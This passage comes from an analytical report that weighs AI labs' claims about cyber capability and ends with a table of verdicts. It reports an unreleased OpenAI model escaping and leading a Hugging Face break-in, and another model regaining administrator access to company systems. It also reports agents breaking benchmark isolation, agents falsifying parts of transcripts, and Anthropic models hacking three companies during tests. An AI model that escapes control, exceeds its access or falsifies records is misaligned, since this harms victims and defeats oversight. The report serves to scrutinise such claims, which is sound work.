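The break-in also doesn't show that the High rating was right, because nobody has published a test of what several hundred Sol agents could do together without the stronger model. OpenAI's benchmark was supposed to keep every agent isolated, but in July the agents divided up work and shared results. Wijk and colleagues judged that this let the agents reach milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A rating based on isolated agents could therefore be too low for a group of the same agents. OpenAI acknowledged a limit of this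 kind in Sol's launch post, writing that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", so it is hard to argue that the company presented its test results as the most Sol could do.

OpenAI describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to Sol but trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had published no rating for it, so no public claim could count as an understatement. But anyone who used Sol's rating to judge the most capable system inside OpenAI would have badly underestimated that system, and the public learned of the stronger model only because it had escaped.

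In its August warning about Astra, OpenAI said that the model had not taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In a technical report later that month, OpenAI disclosed that another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to some of the company's own systems on 19 July. The first statement was accurate, but the later disclosure is further evidence that the warning was justified.

The METR investigation also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of them about Sol's rating. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR again took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The investigators acknowledged that wanting to encourage companies to invite outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

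The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those transcripts, mostly in small tests. The 95% figure is probably still sound, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that they had records for nearly all of the agents involved.

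The escapes by Anthropic's models are weaker evidence of hacking ability and mainly showed poor containment. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reports that the models broke into three companies during tests after a contractor mistakenly gave them internet access, and that they used no previously unknown flaws.

### Verdicts on the main claims

These cases can't show how often publishers distort their findings. People argued about them because the claims were dramatic or the publishers were famous, and nobody has checked most ordinary system cards and threat reports as closely. Checking may also get harder. One interviewee said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have only five days.

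| Claim | Alleged distortion | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a leap in exploit development | Hype to win customers and influence | About 7 months ahead of trend; first to finish both AISI simulations | Largely supported, but not tested against active defenders |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws | Hype | Recorded flaws rose sharply, but so did spending; one low-severity flaw in curl | Strong ability confirmed; size of the advance unknown |
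| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | Inflated severity ratings | Mozilla rated 180 as high; curl's maintainers rejected most ratings from a later Anthropic scan | Partly confirmed; the total remains uncertain |
| GPT-5.5 and small models can match Mythos Preview | Rivals and sceptics playing it down | Equal on short tasks; behind on long attacks and exploits | True of some tasks, wrong as a general claim |
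| Claude did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign | Exaggeration to sell AI or shape rules | No outside review of the logs | Unresolved |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Exaggeration that helped a security vendor | MIT Sloan took the paper down | Unsupported; true share unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is High, not Critical | Understatement to avoid stricter safeguards | Sol had a minor role in the Hugging Face break-in, which a stronger model led | Understatement not shown; rating not confirmed |
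| GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious Firefox flaws | Advertising | Mozilla rated them high severity and began releasing fixes | Supported; does not by itself establish the Critical rating |
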